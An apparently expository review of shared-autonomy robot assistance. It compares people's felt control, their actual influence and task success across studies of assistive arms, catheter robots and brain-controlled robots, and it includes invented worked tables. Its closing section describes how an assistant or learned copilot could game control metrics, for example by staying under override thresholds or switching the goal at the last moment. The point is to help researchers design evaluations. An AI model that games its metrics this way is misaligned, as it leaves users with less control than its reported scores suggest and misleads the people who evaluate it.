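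In the first experiment, 30 people rated their control higher with 33% automation than with no help. Their ratings at 66% did not differ significantly from those with no help, and their ratings at 100% were lower. However, they thought they performed better the more help they had. In a second experiment, 30 other people worked with automation levels from 80% to 95%, and their feeling of control began to decline once automation exceeded 90%. Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution from the person may be enough to keep the sense of agency.

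That conclusion needs a qualification, because the computer always steered toward the same goal as the participants. At 90% automation, someone who wanted to hold the cursor 100 pixels to the left of the centre would have had to steer 1,000 pixels to the left, more than a third of the screen's width. Participants had no reason to try this, so they didn't discover how little influence they had. They couldn't easily find out by letting go, either, because the cursor vanished if they stopped moving it for more than a second.

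### A push in the right direction

Assistance on a screen changes what people see, but a device they hold can also push their hand. Endo and colleagues studied such pushes with 22 healthy young adults, who moved a handle to one of three targets. In one block the device briefly pushed the hand towards the correct target, in another towards a wrong one, and in a third it didn't push. The cursor on the screen followed the hand 300, 500 or 700 ms late, and people estimated this delay after each movement.

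| Push | Rated agency (0 to 1) | Average error in judging the delay | Person's share of the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | −56 ms | 100% |
| Towards the correct target | 0.68 | −78 ms | 77% |
| Towards a wrong target | 0.56 | −47 ms | 80% |

Endo and colleagues conclude that people felt more agency when the device helped them appropriately, although they contributed less. But people rated their agency higher only in comparison with the wrong push, and even that difference was not quite significant (p < 0.07). They gave the highest ratings when they had no help. Their contribution also fell only slightly, from 80% to 77% of the force that moved the handle.

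The delay estimates suggest a different order, with the strongest binding for the correct push. But the overall effect of the push on these estimates was not significant (p = 0.115), and it varied with the length of the delay. The experiment also had no trials in which the device moved the hand by itself. People may underestimate such delays whether they or the device causes the movement, so these underestimates alone are not evidence that anyone felt agency.

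### What reconciles these results

Performance explains part of the difference. Help made people feel more in control in the dot and cursor experiments, where it also made them better at the task. The correct push in Endo and colleagues' experiment did not make people faster, so they had no improvement to credit to themselves.

But better performance can't be enough to make people feel in control, since the cursor tracked perfectly at 100% automation and people felt less in control of it. The part of the task that the help replaces seems to matter too. In the dot experiment, people chose every turn and the computer only removed their mistakes. In the aircraft experiment, the computer chose the heading, so the aircraft was no longer carrying out people's own intentions. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of human–agent interaction, describes an experiment whose results are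 consistent with this. People felt the most agency when they had the most options, and the least when they had only one.

The most direct comparison comes from a study of a remotely operated construction machine, which Wen and colleagues describe in their review. Assistance that combined the operator's own path with an ideal one improved performance and left the sense of agency about as high as in manual control. Another kind, which helped the machine reach the goal without following the operator's path in this way, greatly weakened the sense of agency.

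The sense of agency also depends on how noticeable the help is. The same review describes a driving simulator that steered for people only when the car was leaving the road. Drivers presumably wanted to stay on the road, yet they felt less agency than in manual driving. The review suggests this was because they could easily detect the corrections. People can know that an assistant is active without feeling it turn the wheel, and in Inoue and colleagues' experiment this general knowledge did not reduce the sense of agency.

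So help probably makes people feel more in control when it brings the result closer to what they are already trying to do, without making the choice for them or contradicting the movement they expect. This would also explain why Wang and colleagues' participants felt more in control of an arm that ignored the tilt of the pen, and why people in Javdani and colleagues' grasping study felt less in control of an arm that kept moving without their input.

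The explanation comes from comparing different tasks, devices and questions, so it could easily be wrong in detail. A good test would use the same arm with two assistants that raise the success rate equally. One would steady the person's path to the object they chose, and the other would choose the object and leave the person to steer.

### Does binding measure agency at all?

Researchers first took binding as a measure of agency because it disappeared when the action was involuntary. They have since found similar shifts in judged time when people passively watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a button. The shift may therefore reflect a belief that one event caused another, whether or not the person intended either.

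Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, tested this with 23 pairs of students. Each student held a motorised arm and used it to move a cursor and press one of two virtual buttons. A tone followed 300, 500 or 700 ms later, and the student estimated the delay. Students did this alone, with a partner whose arm pulled on theirs, and with a computer. The computer picked a button at random and pulled the student's hand through the whole movement, leaving them only slight control over the path.

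| Who controlled the cursor | Rated agency (−3 to +3) | Estimate for 300 ms | Estimate for 500 ms | Estimate for 700 ms | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 2.57 | 314 | 489 | 682 | 495 |
| Student and computer | −2.24 | 341 | 491 | 632 | 488 |
| Two students | 0.24 | 387 | 507 | 661 | 518 |

Ratings for working alone and with the computer differed by nearly five points on a scale with a range of six. The average time estimates differed by 7 ms and were slightly shorter with the computer, the opposite of the expected direction. The overall effect of condition on the estimates was not significant (p = 0.300). This is a serious problem for evaluating assistive robots, because binding couldn't distinguish an arm that people controlled from one that dragged them to a randomly chosen button.

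Within the human pairs, binding did correlate with reported agency. Students who felt they had pressed the button intentionally gave shorter estimates, compared with their own estimates when working alone, than those who didn't (p = 0.007). Students who tended to lead the shared movement also showed stronger binding than those who followed.

The paper's title also claims that binding does not reflect the sense of agency in human–computer pairs, but the evidence for that is weaker. All but two students gave the computer condition a negative rating, so Woolford and Suzuki couldn't compare people who felt agency with people who didn't. A computer partner that gave people more influence might have made the ratings vary enough to test this claim.

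They think binding mainly reflects how predictable the link is between movement and result, which would explain both findings. In a human pair, the leader knows when the button will go down and the follower doesn't, so predictability and agency go together. The computer always moved in much the same way, so people could predict the press without deciding it. If this is right, an assistive arm could score well on binding just by moving predictably.

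### Telling a computer what to do

Some assistants take instructions, such as the voice commands in Song and colleagues' system, and do the rest themselves. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) used a simple online game to study how giving such instructions feels. In some trials, people pressed the left or right arrow key, the computer said that direction aloud, and a character then moved that way to win or lose points. In others, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random. People estimated either the time from their keypress to the computer's voice or the time from the voice to the movement.

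Across the 47 people in the analysis, binding occurred between the keypress and the voice, but not between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction made no significant difference to binding. In their ratings, however, people mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they chose the direction, and that they hadn't when the computer chose.

In this game, the ratings matched people's actual influence over the direction, which was complete with the arrow keys and absent with the space bar. Binding did not reflect this difference. Didion and colleagues interpret this as a gap between feeling and judgement, and suggest that systems should encourage people to stop and reflect when designers want them to take responsibility for the result of an instruction.

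The gap may be real, but part of the result could come from the method. The first interval began with the person's own keypress and the second with a spoken word, whose exact start is harder to judge. The researchers also analysed the errors left after a regression removed the effect of the interval's length. In an ordinary regression, these errors average zero over all trials, so if one interval comes out too short, the other has to come out too long. The raw errors in one of their earlier experiments gave a similar pattern. The data are fairly good evidence that people judged the second interval as relatively longer than the first, which is a weaker result than finding that they had no feeling of agency over the movement.

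Ratings performed better than binding in these two 2026 papers. Binding may be useful alongside ratings, especially when people have a reason to give a flattering answer, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the objective measure and ratings as a poor substitute.

### Taking credit for the machine's work

Even a perfect measure of the sense of agency wouldn't measure actual control, because people take credit for luck and, when things go well, for the machine's work, as they did in the dot and cursor experiments. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, had people steer a dot to a target that changed colour unpredictably. Whether a trial counted as a success depended on the target's colour when the dot arrived. People steered almost identically in successful and failed trials, but they reported more control when they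 succeeded.

Small signals can have a similar effect. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), people pressed a key to brake a moving circle. They knew that in some trials the circle would stop whatever they did, which was the case in 86% of all trials. In these trials, people felt more agency over the stop when the circle flashed white at the keypress than when it didn't. A designer might likewise raise users' agency ratings for a robot arm by adding a light that blinks whenever they move the joystick, without giving them any more influence over the arm.

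This matters most when the person's goal and the goal the machine assists toward start to differ. Someone who has fetched the mug with an assistance weight of 0.9 every morning may sincerely report full control. The first time they want the bottle, they could find they can't get it. They may also blame themselves for a spill the machine caused.

### Control that people don't notice

People can also feel less control than they have. According to Wen and colleagues' review, the presence of another person or a robot that could act reduces the sense of agency, even when people have full control. A user could therefore rate an arm as less controllable because they know it *can* take over, even if it never did in that session. If binding does reflect the feeling of agency, people in Didion and colleagues' game lacked that feeling for a movement they had decided completely.

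People may not use control they don't notice they have. The same review reports that people monitor events more efficiently when they control them, and that drivers brake more slowly in an emergency when cruise control is on. The slower braking could have other causes, such as the driver's foot being away from the pedal. But someone who believes the joystick does nothing has little reason to reach for it when the arm moves toward the wrong object.

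The best check combines a rating with a test of influence. Researchers could run the goal-changing test described earlier and ask people how much control they felt in trials where they switched goals and in trials where they didn't. If ratings are high until people need to switch and then drop sharply, the earlier ratings mostly reflected agreement between the person and the machine. If people switch easily but give low ratings throughout, they have more control than they realise, and the designer may only need to make that control more visible.

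### Showing people the robot's guess

A robot can tell the person its guess about what they want. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested this with 25 people who used a game controller to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling with a real robot arm. The assistance was the same throughout, but the robot either kept its guess hidden or communicated it on a screen or by voice. Some versions gave only the most likely object, and others also gave the robot's confidence in the alternatives.

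With every kind of feedback, the robot's guess matched the assigned goal more of the time and changed less often than without feedback. Belsare and colleagues call these changes corrective inputs, but a change of guess isn't quite the same as a correction by the person. The software was identical in every version, so people must have steered differently when they knew the guess, perhaps by pushing more clearly towards the object they wanted. This probably gave them more influence over the goal.

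It is less clear that they felt more in control, because the statistical tests compare trust, understanding and preference, not felt control. Trust rose significantly in only one case, when the screen highlighted the single most likely object in the cluttered recycling task (5.5 out of 7, against 4.6 without feedback). The comparator model gives some reason to expect a gain in felt control too, since people who know the robot's target can predict its movements better. But seeing the robot's wrong guesses might also remind people how much it is deciding.

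### Who took part

Hardly any of this evidence comes from people who would use an assistive arm. The cursor experiments recruited adults aged 18 to 31 who had tested normal for hand–eye coordination, and the aircraft study recruited people at a French aerospace laboratory. Belsare and colleagues recruited on a university campus and left users with motor impairments to future work.

Results from healthy volunteers may not carry over to people with impaired movement. After a stroke, for instance, the brain may keep predicting the movements the arm could make before, so even unaided movements differ greatly from what it predicts. An assistant that restores the intended movement might then increase felt control more than it does for a healthy volunteer. It might instead increase felt control less, if a person who has lost a lot of control is quicker to notice when a machine takes some of what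 remains.

The instruments would also need to change. Endo and colleagues' participants made 405 reaching movements and entered their answers by pushing the same handle sideways. For someone who tires quickly or can't push accurately, the effort of answering could affect the answer. A spoken rating after each trial would take much less effort, and a few planted errors would show whether the person still expects the arm to respond.

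## How control and task success trade off

Collier and colleagues tested the trade-off between control and performance most directly. In their main test, 24 people steered a Kinova arm to a small can of tomato paste at five assistance weights (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), in random order and without knowing which was active. After each trial, they rated four statements on a five-point scale: that the arm moved as if it obeyed their will, that they felt they were controlling its movement, that they felt they were causing the movement they saw, and that the arm did not move as they intended (scored in reverse).

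Agreement with all four statements fell as the weight rose, mostly in the middle of the range. Ratings did not differ significantly between weights of 0 and 0.25, or between 0.75 and 1, but they did between every other pair of weights on every statement. Average ratings tended to be higher when paths were longer (r = 0.52) and lower when disagreement angles were larger. Some trials at high weights had both a nearly optimal path and an average rating above 3, the neutral point. Collier and colleagues take this as a sign that designers could choose a level of assistance that keeps people's sense of agency and still gets close to the best path.

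The evidence that felt control dropped is fairly solid, because the same people tried every weight in a random order and the differences were large. However, the researchers had told participants that the weight was the robot's share of the command, and after each pair of trials they also asked which one had more assistance. People were therefore thinking about the robot's share when they rated their control, and some may have inferred their rating from it. The arm also stopped whenever people let go of the joystick, and an arm that started moving by itself might have received even lower ratings.

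The gain in performance is less informative because the experiment's design almost guaranteed it. Collier and colleagues measured performance by path length, and a robot that heads straight for a known goal takes the shortest possible path. Later papers can easily overstate this result. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that autonomy reliably improved task success, although the result was based on path length.

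### What the correlation adds

The correlation of 0.52 looks like separate evidence that control costs performance, but the assistance weight could have produced it alone. Here are four invented trials by two people:

| Person | Assistance weight | Agency rating | Path length (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.25 | 4 | 50 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 5 | 46 |
| Ann | 0.75 | 2 | 42 |
| Ben | 0.75 | 3 | 38 |

Across all four trials, higher control ratings go with longer paths (r = 0.6), because raising the weight both lowers the ratings and shortens the paths. At each weight, however, the person who felt more in control took the shorter path.

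The correlation pools 120 ratings, five from each person, across all the weights, so it isn't evidence of a trade-off at any one weight. Its p-value, about one in a billion, was also calculated as if the ratings were independent, which they aren't, since some people rate everything generously. Testing for a trade-off at a given weight would require calculating the correlation separately within each weight.

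The link between disagreement angle and felt control needs the same check. The angle is 0° by definition at a weight of 0 and tends to grow with the weight, so larger angles would accompany lower ratings even if people were responding to something else that changes with assistance. The angle would be a much more convincing proxy for felt control if larger angles also went with lower ratings among trials at the same weight.

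### Handing people the dial

In a second part of the study, participants set the weight themselves with a dial while grasping a tall, thin bottle or a golf ball on a tee. They could turn the dial before or during a trial, and the researchers told them that speed didn't matter. Of the 192 trials, 54% had an average weight at or close to 0.5, and 67% had no change in weight during the trial.

The dial started at 0.5 every time, so the results don't show that people like an even split. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the choices, and suspect that using the dial while steering took too much attention. But the default can't explain every choice. If 67% of trials had a constant weight and only 54% were near 0.5, then in at least 13% of trials people must have chosen another weight before they started and kept it.

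The average weight was around 1 (full assistance) in 20% of trials and at 0 (no assistance) in about 5%. So people chose full assistance roughly four times as often as none, although it had given them the least sense of agency in the first test and they had no need to hurry. Perhaps they found steering tiring, or saw no point in it when the robot already had the destination. Each person did eight trials, so the 39 trials near full assistance could have come from as few as five people.

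A better test would start the dial at a random position each time. If people end up near 0.3 after starting at 0.2 and near 0.7 after starting at 0.8, they have no strong preference about the setting. If they end up at the same place from both starting points, they have a real preference.

### Does sharing beat both extremes?

Giving people more control does not always reduce task success. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* reports a clear exception to the pattern in which full autonomy succeeds most often and direct teleoperation least. Thirteen people, 11 of them interventional radiologists, steered a guidewire through a printed model of one patient's arteries. They could turn the wire and move it forward or back, and the AI could take over either or both motions. Only the 11 radiologists rated usability, on a scale from 0 to 100.

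| Mode | Success | Median usability |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, without a robot | 100% | – |
| Direct control of the robot | 95% | 75.0 |
| AI gives advice on screen | 92–97% | 57.5 |
| AI moves the wire forward and back, person turns it | 38% | 50.0 |
| AI turns the wire, person moves it forward and back | 92–97% | 72.5 |
| AI does both on a fixed section of the route | 92% | 77.5 (with the next row) |
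| AI does both on sections the person chooses | 97% | 77.5 (with the row above) |
| Full autonomy | 23% | – |

Most of the shared modes did about four times as well as full autonomy. The AI had trained only in simulation, where it succeeded 81% of the time, and it performed poorly on the physical model. When operating alone, it could not recover from entering a wrong branch, whereas a clinician could pull the wire back.

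But the best shared mode did only about as well as direct control of the robot, succeeding in 97% of runs against 95%. With about 39 runs in that mode, the difference is roughly one run. Steering by hand did better than either and took less than half as long as direct robot control (a median of 29 seconds against 64). Eight of the 11 radiologists ranked steering by hand first. With an AI this unreliable, keeping full control also gave the best results, so there was no trade-off between control and success. The researchers had hypothesised that shared modes would maintain clinicians' sense of agency, but their main comparisons cover workload, usability and preference, with no agency scale.

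The two modes that split the wire's movements suggest that control shouldn't be treated as a single quantity. The clinician controlled one of two movements in both modes, but success was over 90% when the clinician moved the wire forward and the AI turned the tip, and 38% when the roles were reversed. Clinicians who controlled the forward movement could wait until the AI had turned the tip correctly, and stop before a difficult branch. Those who controlled the turning couldn't stop the wire, so the AI could push it forward before they had finished turning and trap it in the wrong vessel.

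Douglas and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in a study of brain-controlled robots. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, each with a robot, to fetch a particular food and drink for each person. In assisted teleoperation, people drove the robot with their gaze, selected objects by looking at them, and chose what to do with each one by imagining a movement, which a computer decoded from electrical activity at the scalp. Shared control was similar, except that the robot drove itself to the destination they looked at. In full automation, they chose a food and a drink, again by imagining movements, and the robots did the rest.

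| Level | Success | Ran out of time | Other failures | Average completion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted teleoperation | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 10 | 3 | 483 s |
| Shared control | 12 of 15 (80%) | 1 | 2 | 425 s |
| Full automation | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | 0 | 5 | 151 s |

Shared control was significantly more successful than teleoperation, but its lead over full automation was only two trials out of 15 and far from significant. So in both studies, shared control clearly beat only the extreme that worked badly, which was autonomy in the artery study and teleoperation in the kitchen study. This is a weaker result than beating both extremes, but it is still useful, particularly if nobody knows in advance which extreme will fail.

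The comparison with full automation also changes both the level of automation and the way people picked objects. Under shared control, people picked objects with their eyes, which worked well. Under full automation, they used the brain-signal decoder, which was right only 59% of the time in offline tests, where guessing would score 50%. Douglas and colleagues say an automated mode with eye tracking might have narrowed the gap.

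The five failures in the automated trials were probably failures of control. A trial failed if the person got the wrong item or time ran out, and no automated trial ran out of time, so all five delivered the wrong food or drink. The robots were good at fetching items, but people had trouble communicating their choices to them.

The level of autonomy had a significant overall effect on one of two agency ratings (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly. The comparison closest to significance favoured shared control over full automation (p = 0.065). The paper's introduction describes teleoperation as significantly worse for the sense of agency, but the reported comparisons don't support this. People generally preferred full automation, and it gave them the lowest workload.

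### Assistance that costs little felt control

*Robot Trajectron V2* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives a better example of gaining performance without giving up control. Its assistant predicts several ways the person might want to go and combines these predictions with the current command. It helps little in open space and more near an obstacle or a likely goal. Twenty-six people used a keyboard to drive a simulated robot past obstacles to a target, with other targets nearby as distractors. They did this without assistance, with the new assistant, and with Javdani and colleagues' all-goals assistance combined with a method that pushes the robot away from obstacles.

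| Method | Success | Collisions | Not finished | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0% | 6 |
| All-goals assistance | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% | 1 |
| Robot Trajectron V2 | 97.3% | 0% | 2.7% | 19 |

People felt less in control with all-goals assistance than with direct control (p = 0.002) or the new assistant (p < 0.0001). The new assistant also performed better than the all-goals version. Compared with direct control, it was faster and took shorter paths, and Song and colleagues report no significant difference in felt control. Any loss of felt control was too small to detect with 26 participants.

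The success rates don't show that people failed differently with the new assistant. Every failure under direct control was a crash, whereas people using the assistant failed only by not reaching the target within 100 key presses. In several of these trials, the assistant had stopped them from going round an obstacle the other way or had held the robot near a distractor. It had learned from paths generated by a planning program, and it resisted movements that people make but the program doesn't. About 14 of the 520 trials failed this way, too few to affect the average rating much, but people had the least control in these trials.

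The same researchers also tested the assistant with monkeys that steered through brain implants. In one experiment, the target jumped to a new place midway, which is close to an ideal test of influence over the goal. One monkey reached the new target in 67.4% of trials with assistance and 79.7% without. By the time it changed course, the assistant was often confident about the old target and overrode the monkey's commands. In another experiment, an obstacle appeared on the way to a fixed target, and the same monkey succeeded in 79.4% of trials with assistance and 57.1% without.

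Whether the assistant improves success thus depends on how often the goal changes. With the assistant, success rose 22.3 points when the goal stayed the same and fell 12.3 points when it changed. If those figures held in general, direct control would do better only if the goal changed in more than 64% of trials. The exact threshold is unreliable, because the two experiments differed in other ways besides whether the goal moved, and all the trials came from one animal. But an evaluation in which the goal never changes would not detect the loss.

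### One dial traces a curve

Farhadi and colleagues describe shared autonomy as a continuum between autonomy and agency, and write that the best systems balance performance with the user's empowerment. This describes well what happens when someone changes the settings on a single assistant. Each setting gives a value for control and a value for success, and together these pairs trace a curve. Moving along the curve often means trading some of one for more of the other.

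Improving the assistant changes the curve that relates control to task success. Farhadi and colleagues also say that accurate inference makes assistance feel like an extension of the user's will, while poor inference produces conflict. An arm that recognises the mug sooner can help more and contradict the person less, so it can improve both measures. Letting the clinician choose when to delegate and giving them the forward movement instead of the rotation are also design changes that no setting of the assistance weight would have produced.

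One assistant *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both control and task success and better on at least one. The control-success frontier is the set of systems or settings that no available alternative dominates. If a system is on the frontier, giving people more control means less success, at least until someone builds a better assistant. Designers can improve a system off the frontier on one measure without making it worse on the other.

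Here are invented results for two assistants, A and B. Control is the number of times people successfully switch goals partway through a task, as a percentage of the number they manage with direct teleoperation. Task success is measured in ordinary trials, where the goal stays the same.

| Assistant and setting | Control | Success | A setting that dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | 100% | 60% | None |
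| A, low | 90% | 70% | None |
| A, medium | 70% | 78% | B, medium |
| A, high | 45% | 80% | B, medium or high |
| A, full autonomy | 0% | 75% | A, medium or high, among others |
| B, low | 95% | 68% | None |
| B, medium | 80% | 82% | None |
| B, high | 50% | 90% | None |

Assistant A does worse on both control and task success at full autonomy than at its medium setting, because nobody can correct its wrong guesses. So part of an assistant's curve can lie off the frontier.

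B at medium beats A at medium on both success and control, so there is no real trade-off between the two assistants. But suppose a researcher tests A only at medium and B only at high. B succeeds more often (90% against 78%) but leaves people less control (50% against 70%), and the researcher reports a trade-off. Researchers who test each assistant at only one setting, as many do, can't tell a worse design from a badly chosen setting.

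### Comparing at matched success and matched control

To separate the two, researchers can compare the assistants where they are equal on one of the measures. It takes three steps:

1. Test each assistant at several settings, with direct teleoperation as a common reference, and plot control against success.
2. At the same success rate, read off how much control each leaves. A at medium succeeds 78% of the time with 70% control. A straight line between B's low and medium settings reaches 78% success with 84% control, so B leaves people 14 points more.
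3. At the same level of control, read off how often each succeeds. At 70% control, A succeeds 78% of the time and B about 85%.

Both comparisons are useful because people have different priorities. Someone who needs the arm to work four times in five will want to know how much control they keep at that success rate, while someone who insists on being able to change their mind will want to know how much keeping that ability lowers the success rate.

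The straight lines are guesses about settings nobody tested. At its low setting, A is on the frontier in the table, with 90% control and 70% success. The line between B's low and medium settings passes just above it, at about 73% success for the same control. If that is right, A is on the frontier only because nobody tested B between those two settings, and it would be sensible to do so. Testing many closely spaced settings would be wasteful, though, because Collier and colleagues found that most people could notice a difference of 0.2 in the assistance weight but not one of 0.1.

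Real points on such a plot are also uncertain. In the brain-control study, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 96% for 12 successes out of 15, and about 38% to 88% for 10 out of 15. These intervals overlap too much to tell which of the two results belongs on the frontier.

A claim of dominance needs evidence about both control and task success, and "no significant difference" in control is weak evidence that none was lost. Researchers could decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, such as half a point on a seven-point scale, and then check whether the confidence interval excludes a loss of that size. Song and colleagues may well have the data to do this for their control ratings.

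A group average can mislead even with plenty of data, because each person has their own trade-off curve. B at medium may dominate A for the group, while a person with a severe tremor does better with A if B classifies the tremor as a change of goal. For a device that one person will use for years, the curve to measure is that person's own. Several trials at three or four settings, spread over a few days, might be enough to rule out the bad settings.

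### Three assistants and three winners

The example so far has used one measure of control, and the ranking can change completely with others. Suppose three robot arms fetch either a mug or a bottle, and each brings the other object whenever it fails. The numbers are again invented.

- The nudging arm pulls the hand gently towards the object it thinks the person wants, all the way.
- The switching arm follows the joystick almost perfectly until the last half-second, when it usually goes for the mug.
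- The route-planning arm works out which object the person is pushing towards and takes its own path there.

| | Nudging arm | Switching arm | Route-planning arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings the mug when the person wants it | 88% | 100% | 84% |
| Brings the bottle when the person wants it | 68% | 20% | 84% |
| Success if 80% of trials are for the mug | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Average disagreement angle | 12° | 4° | 45° |
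| Override rate | 60% | 5% | 95% |
| Influence over the goal | 56 points | 20 points | 68 points |
| Felt control (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

The success rates are identical, so the ranking depends on how control is measured. The switching arm ranks first and the route-planning arm last by disagreement angle or override rate, but the order reverses when the measure is influence over the goal. The nudging arm ranks first on felt control. The switching arm also does fairly well on that measure, because most people want the mug most of the time and rarely find out what the arm does to the bottle.

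The term "control-success frontier" means little without a stated measure of control. The switching arm dominates the other two when control is measured by the disagreement angle, but the route-planning arm does when it is measured by influence over the goal.

It would be hard to justify choosing the switching arm for fetching things based on any of these numbers, since four times out of five it does not bring the bottle.

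The choice between the other two is closer. The route-planning arm is better at bringing the right object, but someone who hates the way it moves may stop using it. The nudging arm is clearly the better choice for painting or wiping a table, where the path itself is the goal.

The equal success rates come from the mix of trials. If people wanted the mug and the bottle equally often, the nudging arm would succeed in 78% of trials, the switching arm in 60% and the route-planning arm in 84%. In this set-up, with two equally common goals and every failure bringing the other object, there is an exact relation:

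success rate = 50% + ½ × influence over the goal

When researchers assign goals evenly and hide them from the machine, success rate is a fair measure of a person's influence over the goal. It doesn't measure their influence over the path or how they felt.

### One score or several?

A designer has to ship one assistant, and a training algorithm needs one number to improve. The obvious way to get it is to add the measures together:

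score = success + c × control

Here c is how many points of success a point of control is worth, much like the value of steering in the earlier comparison of two assistants. The best argument for a combined score is that anyone choosing between settings has to make a judgment about c, even if they never write it down. A team that picks B at high over B at medium gives up 30 points of control for 8 points of success, which implies a c of less than 0.27. Fixing c before the experiment also stops researchers from emphasising whichever measure came out well.

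Each user has their own c. In Gopinath and colleagues' study, uninjured people turned the assistance down between tasks, while people with spinal cord injuries turned it up. A single published score would apply the same c to both groups. Readers also couldn't tell from it which measure of control was used, and the three arms show how much the score depends on that choice.

A published score can also be wrong in less obvious ways. Song and colleagues divide the average time of successful trials by the success rate and interpret the result as the time needed for one success. This corrects a real problem, because an assistant that rescues difficult trials looks slow if only successful trials are timed. In the artery study, full autonomy had a median time of 59.5 seconds when it succeeded, compared with 72 seconds for the modes that delegated sections to the AI. Dividing by the success rates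 gives roughly 260 seconds for full autonomy and 76 for the delegating modes, though these figures are approximate because they use medians instead of averages.

But the interpretation holds only if a failed trial takes as long as a successful one. In the monkey experiments, failures ran to the ten-second limit, so the score overstates how well direct control performed, since it failed more often when there were obstacles. The interpretation also requires that people can try again after a failure, which is an unreasonable assumption when the task is guiding a wire through someone's artery.

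Reporting the measures separately avoids these problems, and readers can still apply their own c. It helps to tell them which values of c favour which setting. For the assistants A and B, the answer is:

| A point of control is worth | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.27 points of success | B, high |
| 0.27 to 0.93 | B, medium |
| 0.93 to 1.6 | B, low |
| More than 1.6 | Direct teleoperation |

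People who disagree about whether control is worth 0.3 or 0.9 can still agree on B at medium. A never wins, whatever c is.

Many people would find it hard to choose a value for c. It may be easier to set a minimum, such as being able to change goals at least three quarters as often as with direct teleoperation, and then choose the most successful setting that meets it. This again gives B at medium. A minimum is also a value judgement, and a slightly arbitrary one since 74% fails and 76% passes, but users can understand it and dispute it.

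### How to score well without helping

An assistant that does nothing gets perfect scores for control. Its disagreement angle is 0°, it never overrides anyone, and people can change goals exactly as well as with direct teleoperation. These scores are accurate because the person does have full control, but they are misleading when a paper presents them as an achievement of the assistant. Including direct teleoperation on the same plot guards against this, because readers can see that an assistant with the same success, speed and effort provides no assistance.

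Assistance may do nothing on easy trials and fail to help on hard ones. If most trials are easy, its averages still look fine, so results for the hard trials need to be reported separately.

Felt control is harder to get for free this way. Schaff and Walter's participants rated a placebo that followed every command as less responsive than a copilot that altered them. But it has its own weaknesses, like every other measure:

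| Measure | How an assistant can score well without leaving much control | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement angle | Follow the stick for most of the reach and change the object at the end, or keep the direction and cut the speed | The worst half-second, and executed speed as a share of commanded speed |
| Override rate | Keep every change just below the threshold | The total distance between the commanded path and the actual one |
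| Share of time the person is active | Make the person hold the joystick for the arm to move at all | Whether pushing in another direction changes the motion |
| Influence over the goal | Respond reliably but wrongly, bringing the bottle whenever the person steers for the mug | Success at the goals people chose |
| Successful goal changes | Wait as long as possible before moving towards either object | Completion time |
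| Felt control | Help only towards the goal the person already has, or add a light that blinks with the joystick | A change of goal, followed by another rating |

The second row can involve large movements. If the threshold is 5 cm per second and an assistant pushes a person's hand to the left at 4.9 cm per second for ten seconds, the hand moves 49 cm unless the person pushes back, but the override rate is still 0%.

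A robot arm can fit the third row for harmless reasons, as Collier and colleagues' arm did at an assistance weight of 1. Measured by active time, the person would have been in control whenever the arm was moving, although they could stop it and set its speed but not steer it.

Penalizing a learned copilot for each override pushes it to find ways to change the outcome with few overrides, even if nobody intends this. A single switch at the moment of grasping incurs about the smallest penalty. Researchers who train an assistant on one measure of control should therefore evaluate it on another that wasn't used in training. For a copilot trained to make small corrections, a good test would be a change of goal halfway through the reach, which it can't handle with small corrections alone.
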